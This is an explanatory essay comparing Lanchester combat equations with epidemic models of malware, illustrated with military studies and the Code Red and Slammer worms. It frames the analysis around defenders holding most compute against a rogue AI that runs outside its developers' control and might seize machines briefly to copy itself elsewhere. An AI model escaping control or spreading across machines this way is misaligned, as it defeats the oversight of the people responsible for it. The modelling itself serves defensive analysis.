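# Lanchester and epidemic models of cyber conflict, and what a compute majority is worth against a rogue AI

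## Exploits, infected machines and the two sets of equations

Mathematical models of cyber conflict track how many computers in a network the attacker and the defender each control. Most of the mathematics comes from two older sets of equations. Lanchester's *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) modeled battle as two forces wearing each other down and worked out how much superior numbers are worth. Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927) modeled how disease passes from infected people to healthy ones. Later researchers applied the epidemic equations to malware (hostile software).

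The two sets of equations differ on how much a majority of machines protects defenders. Suppose a rogue AI, an AI system running outside its developers' and operators' control and acting against their interests, holds 5% of all machines, and defenders hold the other 95%. In Lanchester's equations, the defenders' majority of 19 to 1 is close to decisive. In the epidemic equations, it makes almost no difference whether the AI holds 5% of machines or just one, because the outcome depends on how fast the infection spreads and how fast people clean it up.

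### Hosts, flaws and patches

A host is any computer or connected device that someone can attack, defend or take over, such as a phone, an office server or a rack of AI chips in a data centre. It is a defended machine while its rightful operator controls it, and a compromised machine once an attacker controls all or part of it. Below, a hostile machine means any machine the attacker uses, whether compromised or rented.

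Attackers often get inside through a flaw in software. They can also use stolen passwords or deceive employees, and the simple models do not distinguish between these methods. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain control of a machine. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so it has no official fix. An n-day is a flaw that is publicly known but not yet fixed everywhere. N-days stay useful to attackers because a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, protects only the machines on which it is installed. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human action, so its speed does not depend on anyone opening an attachment.

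Compute is the computing power available to run or train AI systems. It is related to the number of hosts but not the same, since a data-centre processor does vastly more work than a home router. Defenders have a compute majority when they and the AI systems loyal to them hold most of the compute. An ordinary criminal uses a compromised machine mainly to get money or data, but a rogue AI could also run on it.

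### Rival goods and goods that use destroys

Much of the disagreement between the models is about what the two sides expend when they fight. Discussions of cyber weapons tend to conflate two properties that matter here. Something is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, and it is used up if it is lost through use, as ammunition is.

| | Rival? | Used up? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Yes: he cannot fight in two places at once | No, though the enemy may kill him |
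| Shell | Yes | Yes, on firing |
| File | No: a copy takes nothing from the original | No |
| Exploit | No: many machines can run it at the same moment | Not by running, but perhaps by being noticed |
| Host | Yes: it has only so much processor time | No, though it can change hands |

Exploits are hard to model because using one doesn't consume it but may expose it. An attacker can run the same code against one host or a hundred thousand, and it works as well the last time as the first. But every run may leave traces. If a defender notices them, identifies the flaw and gets the maker to issue a patch, the exploit is burned, and every copy loses value at once, including copies the attacker has never used. Firing a shell uses up only that shell, whereas an attacker may use an exploit a thousand times without loss or ruin every copy with one careless use.

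Unlike a dead soldier, a compromised machine can also start working for the attacker within seconds, and its operator can get it back by wiping it and reinstalling the software. Lanchester's equations have no term for units that change sides, while the epidemic equations describe only such changes.

### The square law

Let A be the number of defended machines and B the number of hostile ones. Each hostile machine puts b defended machines out of action per unit of time, and each defended machine does the same to a hostile machines. Then

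dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA.

Each side shrinks at a rate set only by how many enemies are shooting at it. To find the winner there is no need to solve for the numbers at every moment. Dividing one equation by the other removes time:

dA/dB = bB / aA,  so  aA dA = bB dB.

Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the fight:

aA² − bB² = constant.

Because aA² − bB² is constant, it cannot change sign, so only one side can ever reach zero (MacKay 2005, *Lanchester combat models*). If aA² exceeds bB² at the start, the hostile side reaches zero. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers.

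The square arises because a larger force fires more and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In Lanchester's example, a machine-gunner does the damage of sixteen riflemen. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 such gunners, not the 63 that dividing by sixteen would suggest. When 250 gunners face 1,000 enemy riflemen, four riflemen shoot at each gunner, so he lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does only four riflemen's work before he falls.

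The assumptions about aiming are strong. Every unit can reach every enemy, knows where a live one is, and switches to another as soon as its target falls. Finding a target gets no harder when few remain. The assumptions about losses are just as strong. A unit that is hit is gone for good, nobody repairs, replaces or captures it, and both sides fight to the end.

### The linear law

Lanchester also considered troops who cannot see individual enemies and fire into an area where they know the enemy to be. Now the number of hits depends on how many are shooting and on how thickly the targets stand. If the area stays fixed, both losses are proportional to the product of the two forces:

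dA/dt = −bAB  and  dB/dt = −aAB.

Division now removes the numbers as well as the time, leaving dA/dB = b/a. The conserved quantity is

aA − bB = constant,

and fighting strength grows in plain proportion to numbers. A larger force still shoots more, but it also gives the enemy more to hit, and the two effects cancel. Losses are as permanent as before. The same law follows from a series of single combats, which is how Lanchester pictured ancient warfare: on a narrow front the extra men of the larger army stand behind the line and wait.

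Under aimed fire, a and b are kills per shooter, but under unaimed fire they are kills per shooter for each target in the area, so only the ratio b/a can be compared between the two laws.

Which side wins can depend on which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each again worth sixteen riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at a stretch of ground, the linear law applies and the riflemen lose, since 1,600 is more than 1,200. If they advance until they can see and aim at each gunner, the square law applies. Even if half of them die on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000.

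A machine that tries network addresses at random across a fixed range is like a force firing into an area, and its success rate falls as vulnerable hosts become scarce. Working from an accurate list of live targets is like aimed fire. A hostile machine that hides well may be able to aim at defenders who can only search for it, and Lanchester exempted a concealed or dug-in force from the square law.

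### One million machines

The example for all the models is a network of 1,000,000 machines, of which defenders hold 950,000 and the attacker holds 50,000. In this example, every machine has the same processing power and the same vulnerability, which is not true of any real network.

Under the square law, the hostile side wins only if b × 50,000² exceeds a × 950,000². The defenders have 19 times as many machines, and 19² is 361, so each hostile machine must be more than 361 times as effective as a defended one. Under the linear law, it must be more than 19 times as effective.

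If the machines are equally effective, the defender wins under both laws but loses far more machines under the linear law. Under the square law, the defender destroys all 50,000 enemy machines and loses about 1,300, leaving √(950,000² − 50,000²), or about 948,700. Under the linear law, losses match one for one, so 900,000 remain. If each machine could knock out one enemy a day, the square-law fight would last about 76 minutes.

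These figures overstate the defender's strength because they assume that 950,000 machines act as one force. MacKay shows that when an enemy can meet a force in N equal parts, one after another, the force's fighting strength falls N-fold. The advantage per machine that the attacker needs therefore falls from 361 to 361/N. If the defended machines are split into 361 networks of about 2,600 each, unable to help one another, the attacker needs no advantage per machine. This weakness is realistic, since companies, households and governments mostly guard their own machines. Under the linear law, division does not weaken the defender, because concentrating forces gives no advantage.

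Most computers also never fight back. A laptop with an up-to-date browser is hard to compromise, but it does not hunt for hostile machines. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is the square of its total number multiplied by its average effectiveness. Suppose one defended machine in a hundred takes an active part in the defence and the attacker spreads its fire evenly over all of them. The defenders' average effectiveness then drops a hundredfold. To win under the square law, a hostile machine needs only 3.6 times the effectiveness of an active defender, and under the linear law it could win with a fifth of an active defender's effectiveness.

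MacKay reads the historical studies as showing that neither law fits real fighting well, even in well-recorded battles such as Kursk in 1943. Analysts have responded by estimating the exponent from the data. In a general version of the laws, each side's rate of loss is proportional to the enemy's numbers to the power p times its own numbers to the power q, and fighting strength is then proportional to numbers to the power 1 + p − q. Aimed fire gives an exponent of 2 and unaimed fire gives 1. One analysis of a range of battles, which MacKay cites, put p at 0.45 and q at 0.75, for an exponent of 0.7. With that exponent, the 50,000 machines would need to be about eight times as effective. Other battles give quite different values, so 0.7 is not a general constant, but it is a reason not to treat the square law as the default. Some writers have nonetheless applied the square law to networks.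 *Lanchester's Equations and Cyberwarfare* (Markowsky and Markowsky, 2021), for example, discusses drones and attacks that flood a target with traffic.

### The epidemic equations

Epidemic models sort hosts by their condition. In the SIR model, S is the fraction of hosts that are susceptible, I the fraction infected and R the fraction recovered and immune. For computers the last group needs some translation. Draeger and Öttl (2018), in *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, a work that joins both sets of equations for a battle in which the troops' equipment catches malware, call it "patched", because a sick person usually gets better unaided and an infected machine does not. The equations are

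dS/dt = −βSI,

dI/dt = βSI − γI,

dR/dt = γI.

β is the rate at which infected machines infect susceptible ones on contact, and γ is the rate at which operators clean and patch infected machines. Each new infection requires one infected machine and one susceptible machine, which is why the equations contain the product SI.

If A stands for S and B for I, that product gives the defender the same losses as the linear law, apart from a change of scale. The models differ only in the attacker's equation. In the linear law, the attacker loses machines at the rate aAB through contact with defended ones. In the epidemic model, the attacker gains one machine for each one the defender loses, and contact with healthy machines does the attacker no harm. The attacker loses machines only through cleaning, and in the basic model the cleaning rate per infected machine doesn't depend on the number of healthy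 machines. A majority of defended machines therefore mostly gives the attacker more machines to infect.

Whether an outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes before someone cleans it. *On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks* (Mei, Mohagheghi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes its value at any given moment from its basic value, R₀, which assumes that every other machine is still susceptible. In the SIR model, R₀ is β/γ, the infection rate divided by the cleaning rate. Suppose an infected machine infects two others a day while nearly all hosts are vulnerable, and operators take a day on average to clean it. Then R₀ is 2, and infections multiply. If operators halve the cleaning time, R₀ falls to 1, and each infection only replaces itself. If they clean machines any faster than that, the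 outbreak dies out.

*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a statistical study of incidents in a large population of personal computers, found that only a small fraction of known viruses ever turned up in real incidents. It attributed this partly to many viruses being below this threshold, which meant that they worked but spread too slowly to survive.

As more machines become immune, more of an infected machine's attempts to spread the infection fail, and the reproduction number falls from R₀ to R₀ × S, where S is the fraction of machines still susceptible. The infection stops growing when S drops below 1/R₀. Pereira (2025), in *Epidemics models in Networks*, gives the example of COVID-19, where an R₀ of about 2.5 means an outbreak starts to shrink once 60% of people are immune. People can patch software before the infection arrives, so machines can reach the same threshold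 without being infected first.

If 50,000 of the million machines are infected at the start, the rest are susceptible, and R₀ is 2, infections peak at about 179,000 machines and then fall to zero, as they always do in the SIR model. The defender recovers every machine, but by then about 813,000 have been infected at some point. That total would matter if a rogue AI needed control only briefly, to steal something or copy itself elsewhere.

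### When cleaned machines can catch it again

Cleaning a machine without fixing the flaw leaves it open to the same infection. So does patching it against one exploit when the attacker has another. The SIS model covers this case by returning cleaned machines to the susceptible group:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI.

The infected share has an equilibrium at zero and, only when R₀ exceeds one, a second at 1 − 1/R₀. Pereira, who considers reinfection a fair assumption for computer viruses, shows that the infected share moves to this second equilibrium from any starting point above zero.

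With R₀ at 2, half of the million machines end up infected, whether the attacker begins with 50,000 or with one. With R₀ at 0.9, the attacker ends up with none, and starting with 50,000 only delays this. The initial 95-to-5 split therefore doesn't affect the final level of infection, though the model does predict a steady 5% infected when R₀ is about 1.05. A stable hostile minority of that size would mean that operators were already cleaning machines nearly fast enough to eliminate it, and that a modest rise in R₀, to 1.25, would raise the attacker's share from 5% to 20%.

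A larger initial share does save the attacker time. This is clearest in the SI model, which has no cleaning and for which Mei and colleagues give the full solution. The ratio of infected to healthy machines grows exponentially at the rate β until every machine is infected. Suppose there are a million machines and each infected machine at first infects one other per day. Going from one infected machine to 50,000 takes about 10.9 days. Reaching half of all machines takes another 2.9 days, and reaching 950,000 takes 2.9 more. Starting with 5% of the machines therefore gives the attacker a head start of about eleven days. That matters a lot if a patch takes two weeks to reach most machines, but very little if it takes a year.

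All of these versions assume thorough mixing, meaning that an infected machine is equally likely to meet any other machine. Mei and colleagues object that this ignores the structure of the network and the differences between its members. In Pereira's account, connections and movement between groups can raise the reproduction number above β/γ or lower it. In the 1993 study of virus incidents, viruses spread more slowly than exponentially. Models of localised software exchange, in which people swap disks with colleagues rather than random strangers, could explain this.

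The equations also hold β and γ fixed, which is reasonable for measles during a single outbreak. In a cyberattack, the attacker can raise β partway through by switching to a new exploit when defenders discover the old one, and an operator can lower it within minutes by disconnecting a network.

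## The view that cyber conflict is attrition between forces

The most developed Lanchester models of cyber conflict come from military analysts and describe physical battles. Two armies shoot at each other, and malware makes one army's weapons less effective. Unlike the units in the square law, the computers in these models do not destroy one another.

Analysts favor the approach for practical reasons. Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, start from the observation that nobody yet fully understands how fighting in the physical world and fighting in information systems affect each other. A Lanchester model expresses the effect of malware in troops lost, which military planners already count, so they can include it in campaign analysis, which compares forces and plans over a whole operation. The equations are also simple. Schramm and Dimitrov (2012), in *Differential Equation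 Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics*, value such models because they run fast, are easy to solve, and let anyone see how the inputs produce the outputs. A planner can change one number and find out, for instance, how many extra troops would make up for slow patching.

### A sudden loss of fighting strength

A thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School shows what kind of trade-off the equations can reveal. Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, compares a cyberattack that weakens an army at a single moment with malware that spreads through it during the battle. ("Kinetic" is the military term for fighting with physical weapons.)

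The sudden attack is the simpler case. Let A be the number of units in the army that suffers the cyberattack and B the number in the army that launches it. Each unit of army A destroys enemies at the rate a before the attack and at a lower rate, a′, afterwards. Army B's rate, b, never changes. The attack then costs army A the following amount of fighting strength:

(a − a′)(A₁² − A₂²).

A₁ is army A's size when the attack takes effect, and A₂ is its size when it recovers. Army A still wins if the attack reduces its margin by less than the margin it had at the start of the battle, aA² − bB².

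In Yildiz's example, both armies start with 1,000 units, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3. Without a cyberattack, army A wins with about 632 units left. The attack cuts army A's rate from 0.5 to 0.05. If the rate never recovers, army A loses if the attack comes while it still has more than 667 units, which is during about the first two-thirds of the time the battle would otherwise have lasted. After that, army B has too few units left to win, even with the attack. If the attack comes at the very start, army A can still win by restoring its systems before it has lost about 255 units. In one of Yildiz's runs, making the disruption 30% longer changed the winner.

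Yildiz also considers a commander choosing between fresh troops and technicians who would restore the army's systems. For reinforcements equal to a tenth of the army, Yildiz concludes that the technicians are better if they would raise the army's effectiveness by more than 1%. That threshold is too low because it comes from squaring the reinforcements on their own, as if they fought a separate battle. Under the square law, an army that grows by 10% gains 21% in fighting strength, so the technicians are better only if they would raise effectiveness by more than 21%.

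### Malware that spreads during the battle

In Schramm and Gaver's model, the malware spreads while the armies fight. They divide army A into S susceptible units, I infected units and R patched units, where S, I and R are here numbers of units, not fractions. Army B is not divided, because only army A can catch the malware. The model has four equations.

dB/dt = −a(S + R) − a′I

This equation gives army B's losses. Susceptible and patched units fight at the full rate a, and infected units at the reduced rate a′. If infection did no harm, a′ would equal a, and the equation would reduce to the ordinary square law.

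dS/dt = −βSI − ηSR − bB × S/A

Units leave the susceptible group when they catch the malware from infected units at rate β, receive the patch from patched units at rate η, or die under enemy fire. Army B fires on all of army A's units alike, so the susceptible group's share of the deaths equals its share of the army, S/A.

dI/dt = βSI − ηIR − bB × I/A

Infected units increase through contact with susceptible ones and decrease as patched units cure them or the enemy kills them.

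dR/dt = ηSR + ηIR − bB × R/A

The patched group gains every unit that it patches or cures and takes its own share of the enemy's fire.

Adding the last three equations cancels every term that involves malware or patches and leaves dA/dt = −bB. The malware therefore affects the battle only indirectly, through the first equation, by letting more of army B survive to keep shooting.

Unlike in the basic SIR model, the patch here also spreads from unit to unit. Infections grow only while βS exceeds ηR, so an army that begins with many patched units can prevent an outbreak even if its patch spreads slowly.

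Schramm and Gaver also derived a rule for deciding when a model has to represent the spread of malware explicitly. The issue behind it is speed. If nobody is fighting and the patch spreads as fast as the malware, they find that infections peak at the time

t = ln[S₀(S₀ + I₀) / R₀(R₀ + I₀)] / (2βA₀),

where the zeros mark starting values. A planner can compare this time with the expected length of the battle. Yildiz, who takes up the point, explains that if the malware and the battle run on very different time scales, the infection either decides the battle whatever the exact rates or has no effect on it. A planner could then use the model of a sudden loss or leave malware out.

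The time of the peak does not show how bad the outbreak is. Without battle losses, an army of 1,000 units that starts with 50 patched and one infected has only about five infected at the peak if the patch spreads as fast as the malware. If the malware spreads ten times as fast as the patch, about 840 units are infected at the peak.

Yildiz extends the model so that both armies can catch malware, and uses the faster malware in battles between armies of 1,000 units. Infected units fight at a tenth of their normal rate. The two armies annihilate each other without malware, but if one army starts with a single infected unit, the other wins clearly. Starting with 50 or even 500 infected units instead of one barely changes the result or the length of the battle. As in the epidemic models, the initial number of infections matters little when malware spreads quickly.

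When both armies start with one infected unit, an army that is 13% larger wins. It loses that advantage if its patch spreads 44% more slowly than the enemy's, or if it starts with 72% fewer patched units. Malware that spreads 160 times faster in the larger army is not quite enough to change the winner, because the original malware already infects almost every unit it can early in the battle. In this example, a planner would do better to speed up patching than to slow down the malware.

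### Detection and uncertainty

In these models everything changes gradually, but a defender's response often begins with a single event, such as an administrator noticing an intruder. Schramm and Dimitrov, also at the Naval Postgraduate School, point out that a piece of malware cannot be "half discovered". They use different equations for the phases before and after discovery, and calculate the probability that discovery has happened by any given time.

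Their cyber example has 100,000 machines, of which 100 are infected at the start. In each round, every infected machine contacts another at random and, if that machine is susceptible, infects it with a probability of 1%. Administrators monitor 20 machines and detect the malware on each infected one with a probability of about 1% per round. After the first detection, a fifth of the unpatched machines install the patch in each round.

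With these numbers, the defender has an even chance of detecting the malware by about round 360, when it has reached about 3,500 machines. Monitoring 40 machines would cut that to about 1,800 machines. After detection, the number of infected machines halves roughly every three rounds. Schramm and Dimitrov hoped that their model would help with the choice between detectors and faster patches. Here, better monitoring would help the defender far more, since finding the malware takes over a hundred times as long as halving the number of infected machines, but this result depends on their assumption that patches arrive almost at once.

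Schramm and Dimitrov apply the same method to a battle between two armies of 100,000. Army A starts out twice as effective as army B, but at a random time, on average after 25 time units, it loses a vital asset such as its communication network and becomes a tenth as effective as army B. Army B wins if this happens before about time 46, which it does in about 84% of battles. They tried to reproduce the average course of these battles with an ordinary Lanchester model by giving army A a single, constant effectiveness, but even the best value fitted poorly. An analyst who averages effectiveness before and after a cyberattack can therefore get the whole course of the battle wrong.

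Planners rarely know the rates that go into such equations, so Draeger and Öttl use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with randomly chosen inputs and counting the outcomes. In their version, both armies have malware, patching healthy units is separate from the slower repair of infected ones, and each side can choose when to attack or start patching.

In a significant fraction of Draeger and Öttl's simulated scenarios, malware reversed the result of the battle. Cyber capabilities tended to reduce the stronger army's advantage. Less intuitively, the most aggressive malware was not always the attacker's best choice, and the defender did not always do best by starting countermeasures as early as possible. All four findings come from one example with very uncertain inputs, and Draeger and Öttl say they gave up looking for universally valid statements to analyze particular situations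 more closely.

Their equations also have a problem. To fit historical battles better, they raise the size of each group of units to a power p, like the exponents analysts have estimated for Kursk and other battles. But they do this separately for the susceptible, infected and patched groups, so unless p is 1, an army's firepower depends on how the malware divides it. With p at 0.45, an army split evenly among the three groups would fire at 1.8 times the rate of the same army in one group, even if infection did no harm.

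### What counts as a casualty

The losses in all of these battles are soldiers, vehicles or ships. Yildiz states that cyber effects cause no attrition in the models, and Draeger and Öttl have a separate group for destroyed units, which units can enter only through physical fighting. The same is true of work on other weapons. Nguyen's *A Simultaneous Cyber-attack and a Missile Attack* models malware that infects a missile defence's command systems, leaving the defenders with less time and fewer chances to shoot. Kılıç's *Effects of a DDoS Attack on a Military Operation* (2018) studies attacks that flood a military network with traffic. Kılıç considers the original Lanchester equations unsuitable for such attacks and combines them with an epidemic model. Kılıç places the attacking computers in a neutral country, out of reach of the battle.

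Applying the square law directly to a network means counting a disabled machine as a dead soldier. Some cyberattacks do cause lasting destruction. In Yildiz's account, the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 of 5,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran, and industrial equipment like this takes time and money to replace. Yildiz also describes a 2013 attack on South Korea that wiped the hard drives of at least three banks and two media companies, but technicians can reinstall the software on a wiped computer.

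In the network of a million machines, the damage depends heavily on how quickly the defenders make repairs. Suppose each of the attacker's 50,000 machines disables one defended machine a day, and the defenders never hit back. If repairs take T days on average, the number of machines out of action levels off at 50,000 × T. That is about 4,200 machines if repairs take two hours, and 350,000 if they take a week. The attacker can put all 950,000 defended machines out of action only if repairs take longer than 19 days. Lanchester's equations assume that nothing is repaired, which is reasonable for a battle that lasts hours but not for a network that people can rebuild from backups.

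### A model of combat inside networks

Mittal, Lesinski and Dabkowski object in *Modeling the Effects of a Cyber-Attack on the Tactical Edge* that combat models are built around traditional weapons and tactics, whose rules cyberattacks do not follow. Spey and Rogozinski (2024) instead start their model from intrusions in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, a US Navy-funded study by the research organisation CNA.

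In their model, each side has a network, teams of intruders, a stock of offensive weapons and a set of defensive tools. A weapon can be malware, a set of techniques or even access to a privileged account. A tool can be a firewall or a routine of checking activity logs. An intruding team waits for a countdown timer to run out, which represents the work of getting into the enemy's network, and then for another while it moves towards its target. At every step inside, each tool has a chance of noticing it. If that chance is p for an easily detected weapon, it is p/w for a weapon that is w times harder to detect. With n equally good tools, the probability that all of them miss the intruder is

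(1 − p/w)ⁿ.

When defenders detect a team, they can neutralise its weapon. This throws out every team using that weapon, and each has to start again with a different weapon. The teams never die, and both sides keep developing new weapons and tools.

Each side's commander can send teams to find and neutralise the enemy's weapons or tools, or to find places of value outside the cyber domain, such as secret files or the controls of a water plant. Only the places of value earn points, and the first side to reach 1,000 wins. Spey and Rogozinski run each scenario hundreds or thousands of times.

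Spey and Rogozinski tested one part of the model against real intrusions. If a defender has the same chance of detecting an intruder at every step, short intrusions should be the most common, and the number should fall steadily with length. They compared this prediction with more than 1,200 incidents from a public database that gave the time from break-in to discovery. They analyzed durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years separately. The predicted curve fitted each group fairly well, accounting for 79% to 95% of the variation.

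This is weaker support than it seems. The fitted curves imply a 25% chance of detection per day for intrusions recorded in days, but a 31% chance per year for those recorded in years. No single detection rate could produce both. People also choose units that give small numbers, writing "two months" rather than "61 days", which alone makes large values rare in every group. Spey and Rogozinski call the validation partial. It covers only how long intrusions last and does not test whether attacking the enemy's weapons or tools is worthwhile.

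Their first main finding is that an intruder has to be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting. They consider an intruder who stays in a network for two years on average, while the defender checks with every tool on each of 220 working days a year. For the intruder to last that long, the tools together can have no more than about a 0.23% chance of detection per working day. That is about 1 in 2,200 for each tool if there are five, and about 1 in 44,000 if there are 100.

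This gap depends on how long the intruder needs and how often the defender checks. If the defender checked only once a month, each of the five tools could have a chance of about 1 in 120 of detecting the intruder per check. An intruder who needed only ten working days on average could succeed against five tools that each had a detection chance of about 1 in 50 per day. The finding therefore applies mainly to long espionage operations, and much less to an attacker who can finish in a few days.

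Their other main finding was that when two sides were equally skilled, the best strategy was to pursue points alone. Effort spent on attrition, by neutralising the enemy's tools or weapons not yet in use, was wasted. Spey and Rogozinski acknowledge that this is partly an artefact of their design, in which points decide the winner and a side cannot lose points it has earned.

They also give reasons that do not depend on the scoring. If a network has 20 equally good tools, removing one lowers the chance of detection by only about 5%, which hardly matters to an intruder who is already thousands of times better than the defender. Destroying a side's weapons gains its enemy nothing until the stock is almost empty, because a side with two teams can do as much with three weapons as with 50. Attrition can work in this model, but only against an attacker with few weapons in reserve. If the defender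 neutralised weapons faster than such an attacker could develop new ones, the attacker would have to stop and rebuild.

Under Lanchester's square law, each enemy killed is one fewer shooting back, so every success makes the next one easier. In the CNA model, an intruder who disables an enemy's detection tool does not stop any of its attacks, and one who neutralises a spare weapon does not weaken its defences, so the larger side's advantage does not grow in this way.

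### How well the laws fit real battles

The best-known success of Lanchester's laws in physical battles does not give the military models a firm base. It is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, the battle for a Pacific island in 1945. American forces landed 54,000 troops on the first day, 6,000 on the third and 13,000 on the sixth. With these reinforcements added, Engel's version of the aimed-fire equations closely followed the actual number of American troops. But as Kılıç explains, the rates at which each side inflicted losses came from the records of the battle itself. The close fit therefore shows that the equations can describe the battle, but not that anyone could have used them to predict it.

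MacKay counts Kursk against both laws, but Şengül (2019), in *Modelling the Effects of Malware Propagation on Military Operations*, reports that the data for the units actually fighting did match Lanchester's equations. Şengül adds that the equations omit leadership, training, morale and weather, and summarises another study that found the models accurate only in particular situations, because armies change their tactics as a war goes on. Schramm and Dimitrov acknowledge that the aimed-fire equations overestimate how effective a large force is against a small one, and in their own tests the equations diverged from the simulated battles towards the end. This particularly affects the case of 950,000 machines against 50,000, because the defender starts with so large an advantage.

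### The modellers' reply

The military modellers wrote before the CNA study, but their work contains a defence. They do not rely on the equations for exact forecasts. Schramm and Dimitrov recommend them as a quick way to find the questions worth a resource-intensive simulation, and as a check on the simulation's results. Yildiz says the numerical experiments give insight into particular scenarios. Şengül accepts that most combat simulations are more complex and forecast better if their many starting assumptions are right, but values Lanchester's models because they need few. On this view, a rough model that shows how much patching speed matters is useful even if its casualty figures are wrong.

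The CNA findings also undermine these models less than they first appear to. Spey and Rogozinski advise an attacker to use intrusions for aims outside the cyber domain, as the attacking army does in Schramm and Gaver's model. The army infects the enemy's equipment to win a physical battle and gains nothing from the infection itself.

Applying the square law to a fight between machines is even harder, because it requires estimates of how many hostile machines each defended machine can permanently disable per day, and how many defended machines each hostile machine can disable. The military models cannot supply these rates because the computers in them do not fight each other.

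## The view that cyber conflict is contagion

The case for epidemic models rests largely on worms. Each machine a worm captures attacks others, so the worm's growth depends on the rates of infection and cleaning and on the share of machines that are vulnerable, not on which side starts with more machines.

When a real worm picks addresses at random, researchers can estimate how fast it is spreading across the whole internet by watching one small block of addresses. That block receives a predictable share of the worm's infection attempts.

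### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software in July 2001, through a flaw that had been public for about a month. In the first version, a programming error made every copy try the same sequences of addresses. New copies found almost nothing that earlier ones had missed, so the worm grew linearly and infected few machines. A corrected version, which used the same exploit, began to spread on 19 July. In this version, each infected machine added to the search, and the worm infected more than 350,000 servers that day.

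Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the corrected version with the SI model, which has no cleaning:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a).

Here a is the infected fraction of the vulnerable servers, and K is the number of vulnerable servers that one infected server finds per hour at the start. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

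where T is the time at which half of the servers are infected. They fitted it to the hourly count of Code Red's attempts at one site and got a K of 1.8.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as its author had programmed it to, and started again on 1 August. This time K was only about 0.7. K is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per hour multiplied by the chance that an address belongs to a vulnerable server, so it falls as people patch. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level.

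Slammer attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, about six months after Microsoft had released a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and reached over 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected addresses, a lower bound. Code Red had to wait for replies from the addresses it tried, but Slammer fitted into a single packet and needed no reply, so it could spread as fast as the network allowed.

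The early measurements fit the S-shaped curve extremely well, until the worm's traffic began to congest the network. At first, each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts per second to infect others. The total across all machines peaked at about 55 million attempts per second, or roughly 730 for each of 75,000 machines.

Moore and colleagues also report about seven new infections per minute for each infected machine. That is too high for a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, because the number of infected machines would double every six seconds. The scanning rate supports the slower growth. With 4,000 attempts per second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts among 4.3 billion addresses, each infected machine would infect about four others per minute, and the number infected would double every ten seconds.

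### Congestion and human response

The SI model has no way for an outbreak to shrink, yet Code Red's attempts declined during its last hours on 19 July. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained this with two additions, which give their "two-factor" model its name. People respond by cleaning infected machines and protecting healthy ones, and congestion slows the worm. Their equations are

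dS/dt = −β(t)SI − dQ/dt,

dR/dt = γI,

dQ/dt = μSJ,

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η.

N is the total number of hosts. S, I and R are the numbers of susceptible, infected and cleaned hosts, and Q is the number that people protect before the worm arrives. J is I + R, the number of hosts ever infected. In the third equation, protection spreads rather like an infection, because more people hear about the worm as it infects more machines. The fourth equation represents congestion. Zou and colleagues set η to 3, so the spread rate falls to 30% of its initial value when a third of all hosts are infected at the same time.

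Staniford and colleagues' curve for Code Red has nearly all vulnerable servers infected by 19:00 UTC, but Zou and colleagues' two-factor model gives about 60%. The two-factor model also reproduces the late decline in attacks, which occurred because more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped attacking before midnight.

However, Zou and colleagues chose five parameters to match the data, and they say that predicting a future worm would require finding these values in advance. Their fit has the same weakness as Engel's fit to Iwo Jima. A later model, by Shakkottai and Srikant, matched the same outbreak fairly well by assuming that protection grew at a constant rate rather than with awareness. The Code Red data therefore support the claim that human response slowed the worm, but do not show how that response grew.

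### The race between a worm and a patch

Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, ask how quickly defenders have to distribute a patch. They first show that a worm's spreading time grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. If each infected machine initially infects β others per hour, a worm that starts on one of N vulnerable machines reaches half of them after about

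(ln N) / β hours.

With 360,000 vulnerable servers and a β of 1.8, Code Red would take about seven hours to infect half of them. The actual outbreak took about as long. Zou and colleagues date its start to around 10:00 UTC, and the midpoint of Staniford and colleagues' curve is just before 17:00. (Moore and colleagues give a doubling time of 37 minutes, but at that rate the worm would have needed more than eleven hours.) A bigger network gives its defenders hardly any extra time. Twice as many servers would have added only 23 minutes, and a thousand times as many less than four hours, provided that the same share of addresses was vulnerable.

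Central servers that hand out patches at a fixed rate cannot keep up with this growth. In Shakkottai and Srikant's model of the Code Red outbreak, the servers supply about 14,000 patches an hour. Infections peak at about 230,000 after seven and a half hours, and clearing them takes about 25 hours.

In their alternative, every patched machine passes the patch on to others, as in Schramm and Gaver's model, so the patch also spreads exponentially. γ now stands for the speed of the patch relative to the worm. If γ is greater than one, the peak number of infections grows only as N^(1/γ). With a γ of 2 and ten patched machines at the start, the system would distribute 36 patches in the first hour at its initial pace, compared with 14,000 from the central servers. Yet infections peak at about 1,800, and the outbreak ends in little more than five hours. If the patch only matches the worm's speed,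 infections peak at about 110,000.

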